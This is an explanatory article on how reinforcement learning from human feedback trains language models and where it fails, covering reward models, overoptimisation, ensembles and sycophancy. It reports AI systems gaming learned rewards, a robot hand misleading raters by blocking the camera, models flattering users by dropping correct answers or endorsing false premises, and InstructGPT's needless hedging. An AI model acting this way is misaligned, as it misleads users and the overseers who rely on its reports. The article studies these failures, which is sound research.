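# Where human feedback fails to align language models

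## How language models are trained on human feedback

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its answers. People compare answers, a second model learns to predict their choices, and the language model learns to produce answers that the second model scores highly. Paul Christiano and colleagues popularised the method in its present form in 2017, and researchers first used it on simulated robots and Atari games. By 2023 it was a key part of training GPT-4, Claude, Bard and Llama 2-Chat.

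Training on human feedback made chat models far more usable but left many of their faults in place. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies et al., 2023) lists faults that deployed models still had after this training: they revealed private information, stated falsehoods (hallucination), favoured particular political ideologies and told users what they wanted to hear (sycophancy). Finding the source of these faults requires some knowledge of each stage of the training.

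### From text prediction to an assistant

Developers first train a neural network on a very large body of text, much of it from the web, adjusting the network until it predicts well which word or word fragment (a token) comes next. The result, called a base model, can continue almost any text, but a likely continuation of a request is often not an answer. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) asked OpenAI's base model GPT-3, in French, for a short story about a frog that travels through time to ancient Greece. GPT-3 produced three more story assignments, none about a frog, which is a reasonable guess at how a web page that opens with a writing assignment would continue.

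A model trained to predict text also learns to repeat the errors of the people who wrote it. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a misconception held by half of all people. Developers may want a model to have information about the misconception, but they certainly do not want it to assert the misconception in half of its answers on that topic.

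In the next stage, supervised learning, people write good answers to a set of prompts, and developers train the base model to imitate them. This produces an instruction-tuned model, which treats a request as something to answer. Developers then move from examples to comparisons because good examples are expensive, and a person who could not write an excellent answer can often still pick the better of two.

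### Comparisons and the reward model

A rater is anyone who judges a model's answers, whether a paid labeller or a user. In the comparison stage, the instruction-tuned model produces two or more answers to the same prompt, and a rater marks which is best. Developers then train a reward model, usually a copy of a language model with its last layer replaced, to take a prompt and an answer and output a single number, called the learned reward.

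A formula called the Bradley–Terry model connects the numbers with the choices:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here r(A) and r(B) are the rewards of the two answers. If A has a reward of 2 and B a reward of 1, the difference is 1 and the formula gives A a 73% chance of being chosen. A difference of 3 raises the chance to 95%, and equal rewards give 50%. Training adjusts the reward model to make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible. The penalty for each comparison is −ln σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)). In the example, the penalty is 0.31 if the rater chose A and 1.31 if the rater chose B, so choices that the reward model rated as unlikely change it the most.

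The formula depends only on differences in reward, so adding 10 to every score changes no prediction. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, describes the procedure as inferring a hidden reward function from preferences that are noisy and may differ from person to person. The Bradley–Terry model, however, assumes that everyone shares one hidden reward scale and treats departures from it as chance.

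Comparisons also don't record how much better one answer is than the other. In an example from Casper and colleagues, a rater always values type A answers at 1. The rater values type B answers at 10 in 40% of cases, but overlooks their merit in the other 60% and values them at 0. Type A wins 60% of comparisons, so the reward model ranks it higher, even though the rater's own valuations of type B average 4. More comparisons of the same kind would not fix this, because the rater would still choose type A more often.

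### Optimisation against the learned reward

In the last stage developers train the language model itself, now called the policy: a probability distribution over possible answers to a prompt. The policy writes an answer, the reward model scores it, and a reinforcement learning algorithm, classically proximal policy optimisation (PPO), makes high-scoring answers more likely. No person needs to read these answers. The training aims at

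maximise E[r(x, y)] − KL(π ‖ π₀) / β

where x is a prompt, y an answer drawn from the policy π, and π₀ the model from which this stage started. The KL divergence measures how far the policy's distribution over answers has moved from that starting point. It is the average, over the policy's own answers, of ln(π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)). The number β sets the optimisation pressure: a larger β makes movement cheaper and lets the policy go further in pursuit of reward. (Many papers, including those of Ouyang and Rafailov, write β in front of the KL term instead, so that their β is the inverse of this one.)

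The penalty keeps the model close to its starting point, because the reward model is reliable only for answers roughly like the ones raters compared, which came from models near that point. Casper and colleagues note that policies trained without the penalty often produce nonsense that scores well. Ouyang and colleagues used a setting equal to β = 50 in the notation above. At that setting, if training makes every token of a 100-token answer 1.5 times as likely, the answer loses about 0.8 points of reward. That is somewhat less than the one-point difference that wins 73% of comparisons.

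Direct preference optimisation (DPO), introduced by Rafailov and colleagues, uses the fact that the best policy for this objective determines the reward differences between answers. The policy's own probabilities can therefore replace the reward model in the Bradley–Terry formula. Developers train the policy directly on the raters' choices, raising the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one, without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning. RLHF, DPO and similar methods are collectively called preference training.

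### InstructGPT and its goals

Raters need a standard for which responses to reward. In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021), Amanda Askell and colleagues proposed "helpful, honest, and harmless" because the words were simple and memorable and seemed to capture most of what people want from such a system. They expected the goals to conflict, most obviously when a user asks for help with something that would hurt others. Yuntao Bai and colleagues adopted the same three goals in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), but worried that their training might align models only "on the surface" and that harmful tendencies would still appear in subtler settings.

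OpenAI's InstructGPT, which Ouyang and colleagues described in 2022, extended the full pipeline from summaries and other narrow tasks to general requests. The team started from GPT-3 models with 1.3, 6 and 175 billion parameters. The supervised stage used about 13,000 prompts with written answers. For the reward model, raters ranked four to nine answers to each of some 33,000 prompts, which yields 6 to 36 pairs of answers per prompt. The reinforcement learning stage used a further 31,000 customer prompts without human labels. This last stage took less than 2% of the computation used to train GPT-3, which helps to explain why other developers adopted the method so readily.

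OpenAI hired about 40 contractors as raters through Upwork and Scale AI. It selected them with a screening test that measured, among other things, how often they agreed with the researchers in flagging sensitive text and ranking answers. Of the 19 who answered a voluntary survey, 22% were Filipino, 22% Bangladeshi and 17% American; about three quarters were under 35, and nearly nine in ten had a university degree. Each respondent accounts for about five percentage points, so the survey gives only a rough picture. To limit costs, OpenAI had only one rater label each of most comparisons.

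Raters preferred the answers of the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of the same-sized GPT-3 85% of the time, and 71% of the time when GPT-3's prompt included worked examples. They even preferred the smallest InstructGPT to the largest GPT-3, a model over 100 times its size. The test prompts came from people using early InstructGPT models, which put GPT-3 at a disadvantage, but the results changed little when the team repeated the comparison on prompts that customers had written for GPT-3. A separate group of contractors, who had supplied none of the training data, preferred InstructGPT at about the same rate.

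InstructGPT also improved on measures other than preference. On tasks such as summarising, where an answer should contain only information from the source text, 21% of its answers contained invented information, compared with 41% of GPT-3's.

InstructGPT still invented facts in one answer in five, and Ouyang and colleagues openly reported this and other faults. It often accepted false premises. When asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating, it produced several theories attributed to "some experts", though it added that no hard scientific evidence supported them. It also hedged unnecessarily. When asked what happens if someone fires a cannonball at a pumpkin, its answer was that no accurate prediction was possible, followed by a list of outcomes. On two tests of social bias, Winogender and CrowS-Pairs, it showed no clear improvement over GPT-3, and an instruction to be respectful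 made its measured bias worse. It also followed harmful instructions in most cases, which the team thought was perhaps its greatest limitation.

### The true target, the rater's judgement and the learned reward

The phrase "human feedback" conflates three things that must be distinguished to explain its failures. The true target is what the developers want from an answer, such as correctness or real usefulness. The rater's judgement is what a person approves of when reading the answer. The learned reward is the score the reward model gives the answer. Of the three, RLHF trains the policy only on the learned reward, which approximates the rater's judgement, which in turn approximates the true target.

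The unneeded hedging in InstructGPT shows how a fault can pass from raters to the reward model and then to the policy. The developers wanted a direct answer where one exists, but they also told raters to reward epistemic humility, meaning a proper admission of uncertainty. Ouyang and colleagues suspect that raters therefore tended to favour answers that hedged, that the reward model picked up this tendency, and that the policy then hedged too, as in its answer about pumpkins. They did not test this explanation, but it fits the way the training works.

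A rater's judgement can differ from the true target for several reasons. InstructGPT's raters had not written the prompts, and Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that the raters may have misread what a user intended. Raters were also instructed to put helpfulness to the user above truthfulness and harmlessness when labelling the training data. The final evaluation reversed that order because truthfulness and harmlessness were, in the team's words, "what we really care about". Even a careful rater with perfect instructions can only approve of what looks good. Casper and colleagues make the general point that a reward model learns what people approve of, which may differ from what is good for them.

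The gap between raters' judgements and the learned reward is easier to measure. Ouyang and colleagues split their raters into five groups, trained reward models on four groups at a time and tested them on the fifth. The reward models predicted the choices of raters in their training groups 72.4% of the time and those of the left-out group 69.6% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Much of the shortfall probably reflects disagreement among people, since the raters agreed with one another only about 73% of the time. The accuracy figures don't show whether the remaining errors are random or systematic, and a policy in training can exploit only systematic errors.

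Developers usually judge a reward model by training a policy on it and asking people which answers they prefer, so an error that raters make consistently will corrupt both the training and the evaluation. The 85% rate at which raters preferred InstructGPT's answers to GPT-3's measures only the raters' judgement. The drop in invented information from 41% to 21% is better evidence that the model does what developers actually want, although people made those judgements too.

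### Tractable and fundamental problems

Casper and colleagues sorted the known problems of RLHF by whether they arise in the human feedback, the reward model or the policy. A few more come from training the reward model and the policy together. They also separated tractable problems, which better methods could reasonably solve within RLHF, from fundamental ones, which no form of RLHF can fully overcome. For fundamental problems, developers must either use another method or compensate with other safety measures. The survey describes 23 problems, 13 tractable and 10 fundamental.

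| Stage | Tractable | Fundamental |
|---|---|---|
| Human feedback | 6, including unrepresentative raters, careless mistakes and deliberate sabotage of the data | 4, including tasks too hard for raters to judge and answers that mislead them |
| Reward model | 1: the difficulty and cost of evaluating it | 4, including one reward for a diverse society and high scores for bad answers |
| Policy | 4, including biases from the base model and a loss of variety in answers | 2: wrong behaviour in new situations despite correct rewards, and incentives to seek power |
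| Reward model and policy together | 2, including reward errors that build up over repeated rounds | None |

Two cases from the survey illustrate the difference between tractable and fundamental problems. In one experiment, raters supervised a robotic hand learning to grasp an object by watching flat images of a three-dimensional scene. The hand learned to move between the camera and the object, which looked to the raters like grasping. A second camera angle might well have fixed this, and Casper and colleagues class limited observation as tractable. In another experiment, people checking summaries written by a model missed over half of the critical errors, although they had unlimited time and all the information they needed. That failure counts as a fundamental problem, and it should get worse as models take on work that few people can check.

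Eight of the ten fundamental problems lie in the feedback and the reward model. If the classification is right, a better reinforcement learning algorithm would not fix most of the serious problems. But the classification is a matter of judgement, and the people who made it say the line between fundamental problems and the rest is not sharp. Several of the listed problems, such as poor behaviour in new situations, affect machine learning in general.

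### Human preference data in current models

Since InstructGPT, developers have come to use other training signals alongside human comparisons. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) still calls RLHF the dominant technique for aligning pre-trained models. *JudgmentBench* (2026) makes a narrower claim, that preferences and rubrics (explicit lists of criteria for scoring an answer) are the two dominant forms of supervision where no automatic check of the answer exists. In mathematics and programming, automatic checks can replace raters altogether. Mellum2's developers chose such checks over RLHF because a program could verify the answer to every one of their prompts (*Mellum2 Technical Report*, 2026).

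There is little public information about how the leading commercial models are trained on human feedback. Anthropic's *Training Data Summary* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 lists "preference data used during reinforcement learning" among the kinds of text in the training corpus. This entry covers preferences from both people and AI systems. In its safety overview of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI attributes the model's better alignment to changes ranging from the pre-training data to the grading in reinforcement learning, but this description does not specify who or what does the grading. Preference data is evidently still used to train frontier models, but how much of it comes from people is uncertain.

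The open training recipe *Rufus-Air* (2026) includes a stage it calls RLHF, but it collected no new human judgements for that stage. It took prompts from a public preference dataset, ignored the dataset's labels during training, and used an existing open reward model to score every answer. Any human judgements used to build that reward model influence the new policy only indirectly, and the people who made them never saw the answers the reward model now scores.

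## How optimisation magnifies errors in the learned reward

Preference training can turn a mild bias in raters' choices into a model's usual behaviour. The training objective combines the learned reward with a penalty for moving away from the starting model, and one policy strikes the best balance between the two:

trained probability of an answer ∝ starting probability × exp(β × reward)

The sign ∝ means that the products on the right still need to be scaled so that they add up to 1. At the best policy, shifting a little probability from one answer to another brings no gain, so r(x, y) − ln(π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)) / β must have the same value for every answer. Solving for π(y|x) gives the formula. PPO and similar algorithms approximate this policy if they run for long enough.

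Training of this kind changes the probabilities of answers the starting model could already give. An answer with a starting probability of zero stays at zero, and a rare answer needs a high reward or a large β to become common. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) therefore look for the source of a trained model's biases in the learned reward, since optimisation can amplify biases but does not create them.

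### A flaw in 30% of answers

Suppose that 30% of the starting model's answers to a prompt share some flaw. When raters compare a flawed answer with a sound one, they choose the flawed one 73% of the time, perhaps because it sounds more confident. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, that corresponds to a reward gap of about 1. If every flawed answer has a reward of 1 and every sound answer a reward of 0, training at β = 1 multiplies the weight of flawed answers by e, or about 2.72. Their share becomes

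0.3 × 2.72 / (0.3 × 2.72 + 0.7) = 54%

At β = 2, the multiplier is 7.39 and 76% of answers are flawed. InstructGPT's setting corresponds to β = 50, where almost no answers are sound according to the formula. The result also depends on the length of training, because a model stays closer to its starting point if training ends early.

Best-of-N selection has the same effect without any training. With N = 4, a flawed answer is selected whenever at least one of the four has the flaw, which happens with probability 1 − 0.7⁴, again 76%. With N = 16, the probability exceeds 99%. Best-of-N uses only the order of the scores, so the 27% of comparisons in which raters preferred the sound answer no longer affect which answer is selected.

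The same arithmetic explains why preference training works when raters judge well. If they had chosen the sound answer 73% of the time, the share of flawed answers would have fallen from 30% to 14% at β = 1 and to 5% at β = 2.

### Goodhart's law

In the example above, answers get worse from the start of training. In experiments, they more often improve at first and then get worse. Researchers usually explain this with Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

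A second example shows how the decline can arise. Suppose that 69.9% of a model's answers are mediocre, with a reward of 0, and 30% are good, with a reward of 1. The remaining 0.1% are nonsense, but the reward model gives them a 4 because nothing like them appeared in the raters' comparisons. The reweighting formula then gives these results:

| β | Good answers | Nonsense | Average learned reward |
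|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (starting model) | 30% | 0.1% | 0.30 |
| 1 | 52% | 3.5% | 0.66 |
| 2 | 38% | 51% | 2.40 |
| 3 | 4% | 96% | 3.88 |

At first, the reward model's correct preference for good answers has more effect than its error, because nonsense is rare. As β grows, the exponential puts more weight on the highest scores, and the error comes to have the larger effect. This is overoptimisation, and developers who watched only the learned reward would see steady progress throughout.

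### Overoptimisation curves

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, made the first systematic measurements of this effect in language models. They needed far more comparisons than they could afford to buy from people, so they used InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model instead and treated its scores as the truth, or "gold" reward. They labelled 100,000 pairs of answers with this model and used them to train smaller reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimised against a smaller reward model and measured the results with the gold one.

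The gold reward rose and then fell. Writing d for the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, the team found that two curves fitted the results:

best-of-N: gold reward = d × (a − b × d)

reinforcement learning: gold reward = d × (a − b × ln d)

The coefficients a and b differ between the two methods. Roughly, a sets the early gain and b the later damage. The best-of-N curve peaks at d = a / 2b and loses all its gains by twice that distance. The reinforcement learning curve loses them by about 2.7 times its peak distance. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-N formula using data up to N = 1,000 and then found that it held up to N = 60,000, so it predicted results they had not used to choose it.

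Larger reward models had a smaller b, so they withstood more optimisation. More data also helped, but only above about 2,000 comparisons. With fewer, the reward models did little better than chance. Four passes over the same comparisons worked no better than one, but a single pass over four times as many comparisons worked substantially better. Policy size mattered less than the team expected. Policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters peaked at almost the same KL divergence, although the larger one gained less from optimisation.

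Gao and colleagues connect the coefficients with different kinds of error. Random noise in the reward model wastes part of the optimisation. If the noise is independent of true quality and both follow a normal distribution, the share of the apparent gain that is real equals

variance of true quality / (variance of true quality + variance of noise)

With equal variances, half of the gain is real. Such noise makes the answers improve more slowly than the learned reward does, but it can't make them worse. The team thinks the decline comes mostly from answers unlike those in the reward model's training data, such as the nonsense in the table.

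The gold model was right by definition, so the experiment left out rater error. Gao and colleagues name this as its main limitation. Their curves describe how a reward model fails to match its labels. The curves would not show the flaw in 30% of answers, because in that case the labels themselves are wrong.

### Recent revisions

The 2022 experiments gave no clean rule for the effect of more data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose that the achievable gain in true reward grows in proportion to

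√min(ln M, K)

where M is the number of comparisons and K the permitted KL divergence. Their reasoning treats answers as random draws from a normal distribution of quality with standard deviation σ. The best of n draws is on average about σ√(2 ln n) better than a typical one, and M comparisons can provide information about at most 2M answers. A policy that may move only K from its starting point can gain at most σ√(2K). Once K exceeds roughly ln M, further movement brings risk without any benefit that the data could support. Doubling the number of comparisons therefore justifies only about 0.7 more units of KL divergence.

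In the experiments, a reward model with 70 billion parameters supplied the labels, and M ranged from 600 to 300,000. For the smallest reward model trained on these labels, √ln M explained 99.2% of the variation in peak gold reward, compared with 57% for a straight line in M. ln M explained 99.0%, so this result is stronger evidence for slow growth than for the square root. For larger reward models, the square root fit significantly better. The experiments used best-of-N and reweighted a fixed pool of answers, with no human labels or policy training, so the rule still needs to be tested in ordinary preference training.

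Overoptimisation also persists in newer set-ups. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) trained models to write stories with an online form of DPO. At each step the policy wrote two new answers to each prompt, and a fixed judge model chose between them. A separate, larger judge rated the policies on an Elo scale, which converts wins in pairwise contests into a rating. The rating of one policy with 4 billion parameters rose to 803, then fell to 501 by the end of the run. It fell even though the policy was trained on new answers at each step, because the judge that chose between them never changed.

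The judge in that run wrote out its reasoning before each verdict. A policy trained with a judge of the same size that answered directly peaked at 961. Judges trained to reason were more accurate than direct judges on a fixed set of story pairs, but the direct judges produced better policies in seven of eight matched settings. Developers who choose a reward model by its accuracy on fixed test pairs may therefore choose the wrong one. The evidence is not conclusive, because the two kinds of judge also differed in how they learned, and the larger judge that rated the policies was itself a direct judge, trained on Reddit votes. A smaller check with a different judge was inconclusive.

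### Overoptimisation without a reward model

The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) lists DPO with RLHF and best-of-N selection among the methods that overoptimise, even though DPO has no separate reward model for the policy to exploit. The main evidence comes from *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* by Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024). They used DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC, to train models with 1 to 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts. GPT-4 compared the models' summaries with summaries written by people.

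With all three methods, win rates rose and then fell as the models moved further from their starting point. Under loose penalties, most models did best after seeing only a quarter of the data. IPO and the largest model were less affected. Gao's formula for reinforcement learning also fitted these win rates well, although a simple quadratic in d fitted them about as well.

Rafailov and colleagues attribute the problem to the comparisons, which don't determine a single policy. Suppose there are three possible answers, A, B and C, and the starting model gives A and B equal probability. One rater prefers A to B and another prefers B to A. DPO's loss is lowest whenever A and B remain equally likely, whatever their combined probability. A policy that splits its answers evenly between A and B therefore minimises the loss, but so does one that almost always answers C, which no rater has seen, and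 splits the rest evenly between A and B. Real datasets cover a tiny fraction of possible answers, so many policies fit them equally well, including some that favour answers nobody has judged.

### Heavy-tailed errors and the KL penalty

The KL penalty is meant to keep the policy where the reward model is reliable. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove that the penalty can fail completely if the errors in the reward have a heavy tail, meaning that the probability of an error falls more slowly than any exponential function as the size of the error grows.

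When rewards have a heavy-tailed distribution, a tiny change in the policy can greatly increase the average reward. Suppose the starting model's answers score above t with probability 1/t³. A policy that gives answers scoring above 1,000 just 1% of the time raises its average reward by at least 10, with a KL divergence from the starting model of about 0.15. A policy that gives answers scoring above a million once in 100,000 times also gains at least 10, but its KL divergence is only about 0.0003. If the probability of scoring above t were e^(−t) instead, each policy's KL divergence would be about 10.

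If the learned reward has a heavy tail, a policy can reach any average reward while staying as close to the starting model as developers like. But if true quality has a light tail, a policy that stays very close barely improves on the starting model. Kwa and colleagues call this outcome catastrophic Goodhart. Their proof shows that such policies exist, but not that training would find them. In the reweighting formula, the weights exp(β × reward) add up to infinity for every β above zero, so no best policy exists. An upper limit on the reward prevents this problem.

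The reward models that Kwa and colleagues tested mostly looked light-tailed. Scores for 16,000 answers from a Llama chat model were roughly normally distributed. The team also searched for token strings with unusually high scores. A policy that used the best one 1% of the time would increase reward by 0.026 and KL divergence by 13.35. But the search covered only a tiny fraction of possible strings, and another test on random text gave an ambiguous result.

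Optimisation can fail even when errors are light-tailed. Kwa and colleagues prove that relaxing the penalty keeps improving true quality if errors are light-tailed and independent of true quality. In Gao's experiments, true quality declined instead, and Kwa and colleagues think this is probably because errors depend on quality. They give an example in which strong optimisation brings no real gain even though the errors average zero at every level of quality. The reward model scores very good and very bad answers perfectly but makes large random errors on middling ones, so the highest scores go mostly to middling answers with lucky errors.

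### Early stopping

Stopping training early limits the damage from overoptimisation but does not improve the reward model. The KL penalty had much the same effect in Gao's experiments. It changed how far the policy moved but did not improve the gold reward at a given distance, although the team warned that this result might depend on their settings.

Developers need some measure other than the learned reward to know when to stop, because the learned reward keeps rising after true quality peaks. New human judgements can show when to stop if raters recognise the errors. Raters would notice the decline well before β = 2 in the nonsense example, but not in the 30% example, because they like the flawed answers. Their approval would rise throughout training while true quality fell, so it would have been best not to begin training.

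### Reward-model ensembles

An ensemble combines the scores of several reward models, on the assumption that they make different mistakes. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, trained five reward models on the same data with different random seeds. They tried using the mean score, the lowest score, and the mean minus a penalty for disagreement. If one model gives a nonsense answer a 4 and the other four give it 0, the mean is 0.8 and the lowest score is 0. Subtracting the penalty, at the strength that worked best for best-of-N, gives −0.48.

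A larger reward model again supplied the gold reward, and the team reversed a quarter of the training labels to imitate disagreement among raters. In best-of-N selection, choosing answers by the lowest score or the penalised mean avoided overoptimisation, even with up to 12,500 answers per prompt. Choosing by the plain mean still led to overoptimisation when labels were noisy. With PPO, the first two methods also needed a small KL penalty to avoid it. A single reward model needed a penalty 20 times as strong, which noticeably reduced the final quality.

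Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, tested ensembles on human preference data and reached a less favourable conclusion. To show why ensembles can help, they first trained 25 reward models for each task and size, varying the random seeds for both pre-training and later training. The models were about equally accurate on ordinary test data, but when two models with different pre-training each chose the best of 16 answers, they disagreed more than half the time. They also disagreed more as a policy trained against one of them. Ensembles outperformed single reward models, and ensembles whose members had different pre-training did best.

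Some errors survived because every member of the ensemble made them. Assistants trained for helpfulness overused formulaic answer formats, and models trained to write factual summaries made them too short. Coste's experiment could not have revealed an error that all raters share, because it treated the gold model's scores as the truth and added only random label noise. In the 30% example, five reward models trained on the same raters' choices would all learn a gap of about 1. Taking their mean or lowest score would preserve that gap, and a penalty for disagreement would not reduce it because the models would agree. The flawed share at β = 2 would therefore still be 76%.

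Ensembles designed to use less computation may make this weakness worse. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) replaces separate reward models with one model that has three output layers, and reports gold rewards similar to those of a full ensemble. But the three layers share all of their pre-training, and Eisenstein's results suggest that much of an ensemble's useful diversity comes from differences in pre-training. *UMM-RM* (2025) describes other ways to reduce computation, such as averaging the parameters of several reward models.

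### Fresh comparisons

Developers can also collect new comparisons as the policy changes and retrain the reward model on them. Raters then see the kinds of answers the policy now gives, including any nonsense that the old reward model overrated. Gao and colleagues used their formula to estimate the benefit. If k rounds of training each cover a distance d/k, and a and b stay the same, the total gold reward is

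k × (d/k) × (a − b × ln(d/k)) = d × (a − b × ln d + b × ln k)

Training in k rounds instead of one adds a gain of b × d × ln k, so four rounds add about 1.4 × b × d. The gain comes entirely from reducing the later damage, and losses from random noise remain. Gao and colleagues derived this result but did not test it, and they expected it to break down when rounds become very short.

New comparisons from the same raters don't correct a bias those raters share. In the 30% example, suppose each round runs at β = 1 and starts from the previous round's model. Raters still choose the flawed answer in 73% of mixed pairs, so each new reward model learns the same gap of 1. The flawed share rises to 54% after the first round, 76% after the second and 90% after the third.

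## Why preference training rewards agreement with the user

Early stopping, ensembles and fresh comparisons do not remove a bias that most raters share. The best-studied such bias favours answers that agree with the user. It can produce sycophancy, in which a model fits its answer to what the user believes or wants to hear, at the expense of accuracy or sound judgement.

### Forms of sycophancy

A sycophantic model may echo a user's opinion. *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations* (Perez, Ringer and colleagues, 2023) tested for this with questions that opened with a short biography of the user. In one, a doctoral student at MIT says that private firms have too much influence over research on language processing, then asks whether the model agrees. Larger models repeated the user's preferred answer more often than smaller ones.

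These were multiple-choice questions with rather artificial users. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2024) looked for the same tendency in more ordinary requests to Claude 1.3, Claude 2, GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2. All five assistants were sycophantic in several ways.

AI assistants dropped correct answers when users challenged them. GPT-4 correctly named China as the largest producer of rice in 2020, then apologised and switched to India when the user doubted the answer. Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted to a mistake on 98% of questions. Accuracy also fell by up to 27% when the user's question included a wrong guess followed by "but I'm really not sure".

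The assistants also accepted false premises. When a user attributed a John Donne poem to Sylvia Plath and asked for an analysis, Claude 2 discussed Plath's imagery, although it could name the real poet when asked. The assistants' comments on arguments, poems and solutions to mathematics problems were more positive if the user claimed to have written or liked the work, and more negative if the user said they disliked it.

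In each case the model's answer changed because of what the user said, though the facts were the same. But some deference is reasonable, since a user's doubt can mean the model has made a mistake. The survey *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) points out that a model can be polite or admit uncertainty without endorsing a false premise, and recommends measuring agreement and correctness separately.

### Agreement in human preference data

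To find out whether raters encourage sycophancy, Sharma and colleagues analysed 15,000 comparisons from the helpfulness part of Anthropic's public preference dataset. GPT-4 compared each pair of answers on 23 features, such as which was more truthful, more polite or closer to the user's beliefs. The team then fitted a logistic regression:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(α₁φ₁ + α₂φ₂ + … + α₂₃φ₂₃)

Each φ is 1 if answer A has more of the feature, −1 if B has more and 0 if they are equal. The coefficients α measure how much each feature matters when the others are equal. The regression predicted 71.3% of choices that were not used to fit it, about as many as a reward model with 52 billion parameters trained on the same data.

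Matching the user's beliefs was consistently one of the best predictors of raters' choices, though not always the best. No single feature changed the probability of being preferred by more than about six percentage points, but training can amplify even a small advantage. A 56% chance of being preferred corresponds to a reward gap of 0.24. If 30% of a model's answers had this advantage and rewards were otherwise equal, the reweighting formula would raise their share to 35% at β = 1 and 83% at β = 10.

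However, raters also favoured truthful answers, so an answer that confirms a false belief gains from agreeing with the user but loses from being untrue. The regression can't show which effect is larger when raters compare a convincing falsehood with a good correction. Sharma and colleagues therefore built such comparisons from 266 common misconceptions. For each, they took 4,096 sycophantic answers and kept the one that an earlier reward model scored highest. When a user believed that the sun looks yellow from space, the chosen answer agreed and claimed that filters on NASA's cameras make the sun appear white.

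Claude 2's reward model scored sycophantic answers higher than a bare correction 95% of the time. Much of that may reflect a preference for detail, because a bare correction was only a single sentence such as "Actually, that doesn't seem right to me." Corrections that explained the user's mistake usually scored higher than the sycophantic answers, but on the hardest misconceptions they scored lower 45% of the time.

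Human raters, five for each pair, also tended to prefer the explained corrections, but less reliably as the misconceptions became harder. The raters had no internet access and were not the users who had stated the misconceptions, so the experiment tested whether they could tell a convincing falsehood from a correction. Some may have shared the misconceptions. More feedback from similar raters would help with easy misconceptions but might not with hard ones.

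Optimising against Claude 2's reward model had mixed effects on sycophancy. Best-of-N selection with up to 32 answers made an ordinary assistant less likely to adopt users' wrong guesses or repeat their mistaken attributions. But during its own reinforcement learning, Claude 2 came to repeat mistaken attributions and give biased feedback more often. In a harder test, researchers instructed a model to be sycophantic and drew 4,096 answers about each of the hardest misconceptions. A perfect judge could have found a truthful answer for about 75% of these misconceptions, but Claude 2's reward model selected one for only 25%.

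### When optimisation increases agreement

Shapira and colleagues worked out the conditions under which preference training makes agreement more or less common. Take a prompt in which the user holds a false belief. Let A be 1 if an answer endorses the belief and 0 if it doesn't, and let w = exp(β × reward) be the answer's weight in the reweighting formula. The trained model's rate of agreement is the average of A × w divided by the average of w, with both averages taken over the starting model's answers. Subtracting the starting rate, which is the average of A, gives

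change in agreement = Cov(A, w) / average of w

The average weight is always positive, so agreement increases exactly when its covariance with the exponentiated reward is positive. In other words, agreeing answers must have a higher average weight than correcting ones. For a starting agreement rate p, the formula becomes

change in agreement = p × (1 − p) × (w₁ − w₀) / average of w

where w₁ is the average weight of agreeing answers and w₀ that of correcting answers. In the earlier example with 30% flawed answers, a reward gap of 1 and β = 1, this is 0.3 × 0.7 × 1.72 / 1.52, or 24 percentage points, which accounts for the rise from 30% to 54%.

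The factor p × (1 − p) is small when the model is nearly certain to correct the user or nearly certain to agree. With the same reward gap, a model that endorses the false belief in only 1% of its answers would do so in 2.7% after training. Shapira and colleagues conclude that a confident model is largely unaffected. But this holds only when optimisation is mild. At β = 5, training weights an agreeing answer 148 times as heavily as a correction, and the share of answers endorsing the false belief rises from 1% to 60%.

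Best-of-N selection follows a similar rule:

change in agreement = N × Cov(A, U^(N−1))

Here U is the share of the starting model's answers that score no higher than a given answer. That answer wins if none of the other N − 1 draws scores higher, which has probability U^(N−1). Both rules require knowing the rewards, and a full explanation of sycophancy must also connect them to raters' choices.

### From raters' choices to the learned reward

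Only some comparisons matter for this connection. A choice between two agreeing answers says nothing about whether agreement is better than correction, and neither does a choice between two corrections. Shapira and colleagues therefore define a bias statistic over mixed pairs, in which one answer agrees and the other corrects:

B = average of ln(P / (1 − P))

where P is the probability that raters choose the agreeing answer. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, ln(P / (1 − P)) is the difference between the two rewards. B is then the average reward of agreeing answers minus the average reward of corrections. When β is small, w is approximately 1 + β × reward, so the sign of B determines whether agreement becomes more or less common.

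Preference training can make agreement rarer even when raters prefer it in most comparisons with a correction, because the effect also depends on how heavily agreement loses in the rest. Suppose that 90% of agreeing answers are tactful and beat any correction 60% of the time, while 10% are grovelling and win only 1% of the time. Agreement wins 54% of comparisons overall. But the log-odds of winning are 0.41 for the tactful answers and −4.60 for the grovelling ones, so the average is −0.09. Very weak optimisation would therefore make agreement slightly rarer.

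Stronger optimisation can turn a fall in agreement into a rise. In this example, agreement starts to increase once β exceeds about 0.1, because the tactful answers gain more weight than the grovelling ones can still lose. Agreement rises from a starting share of 30% to 37% at β = 1.

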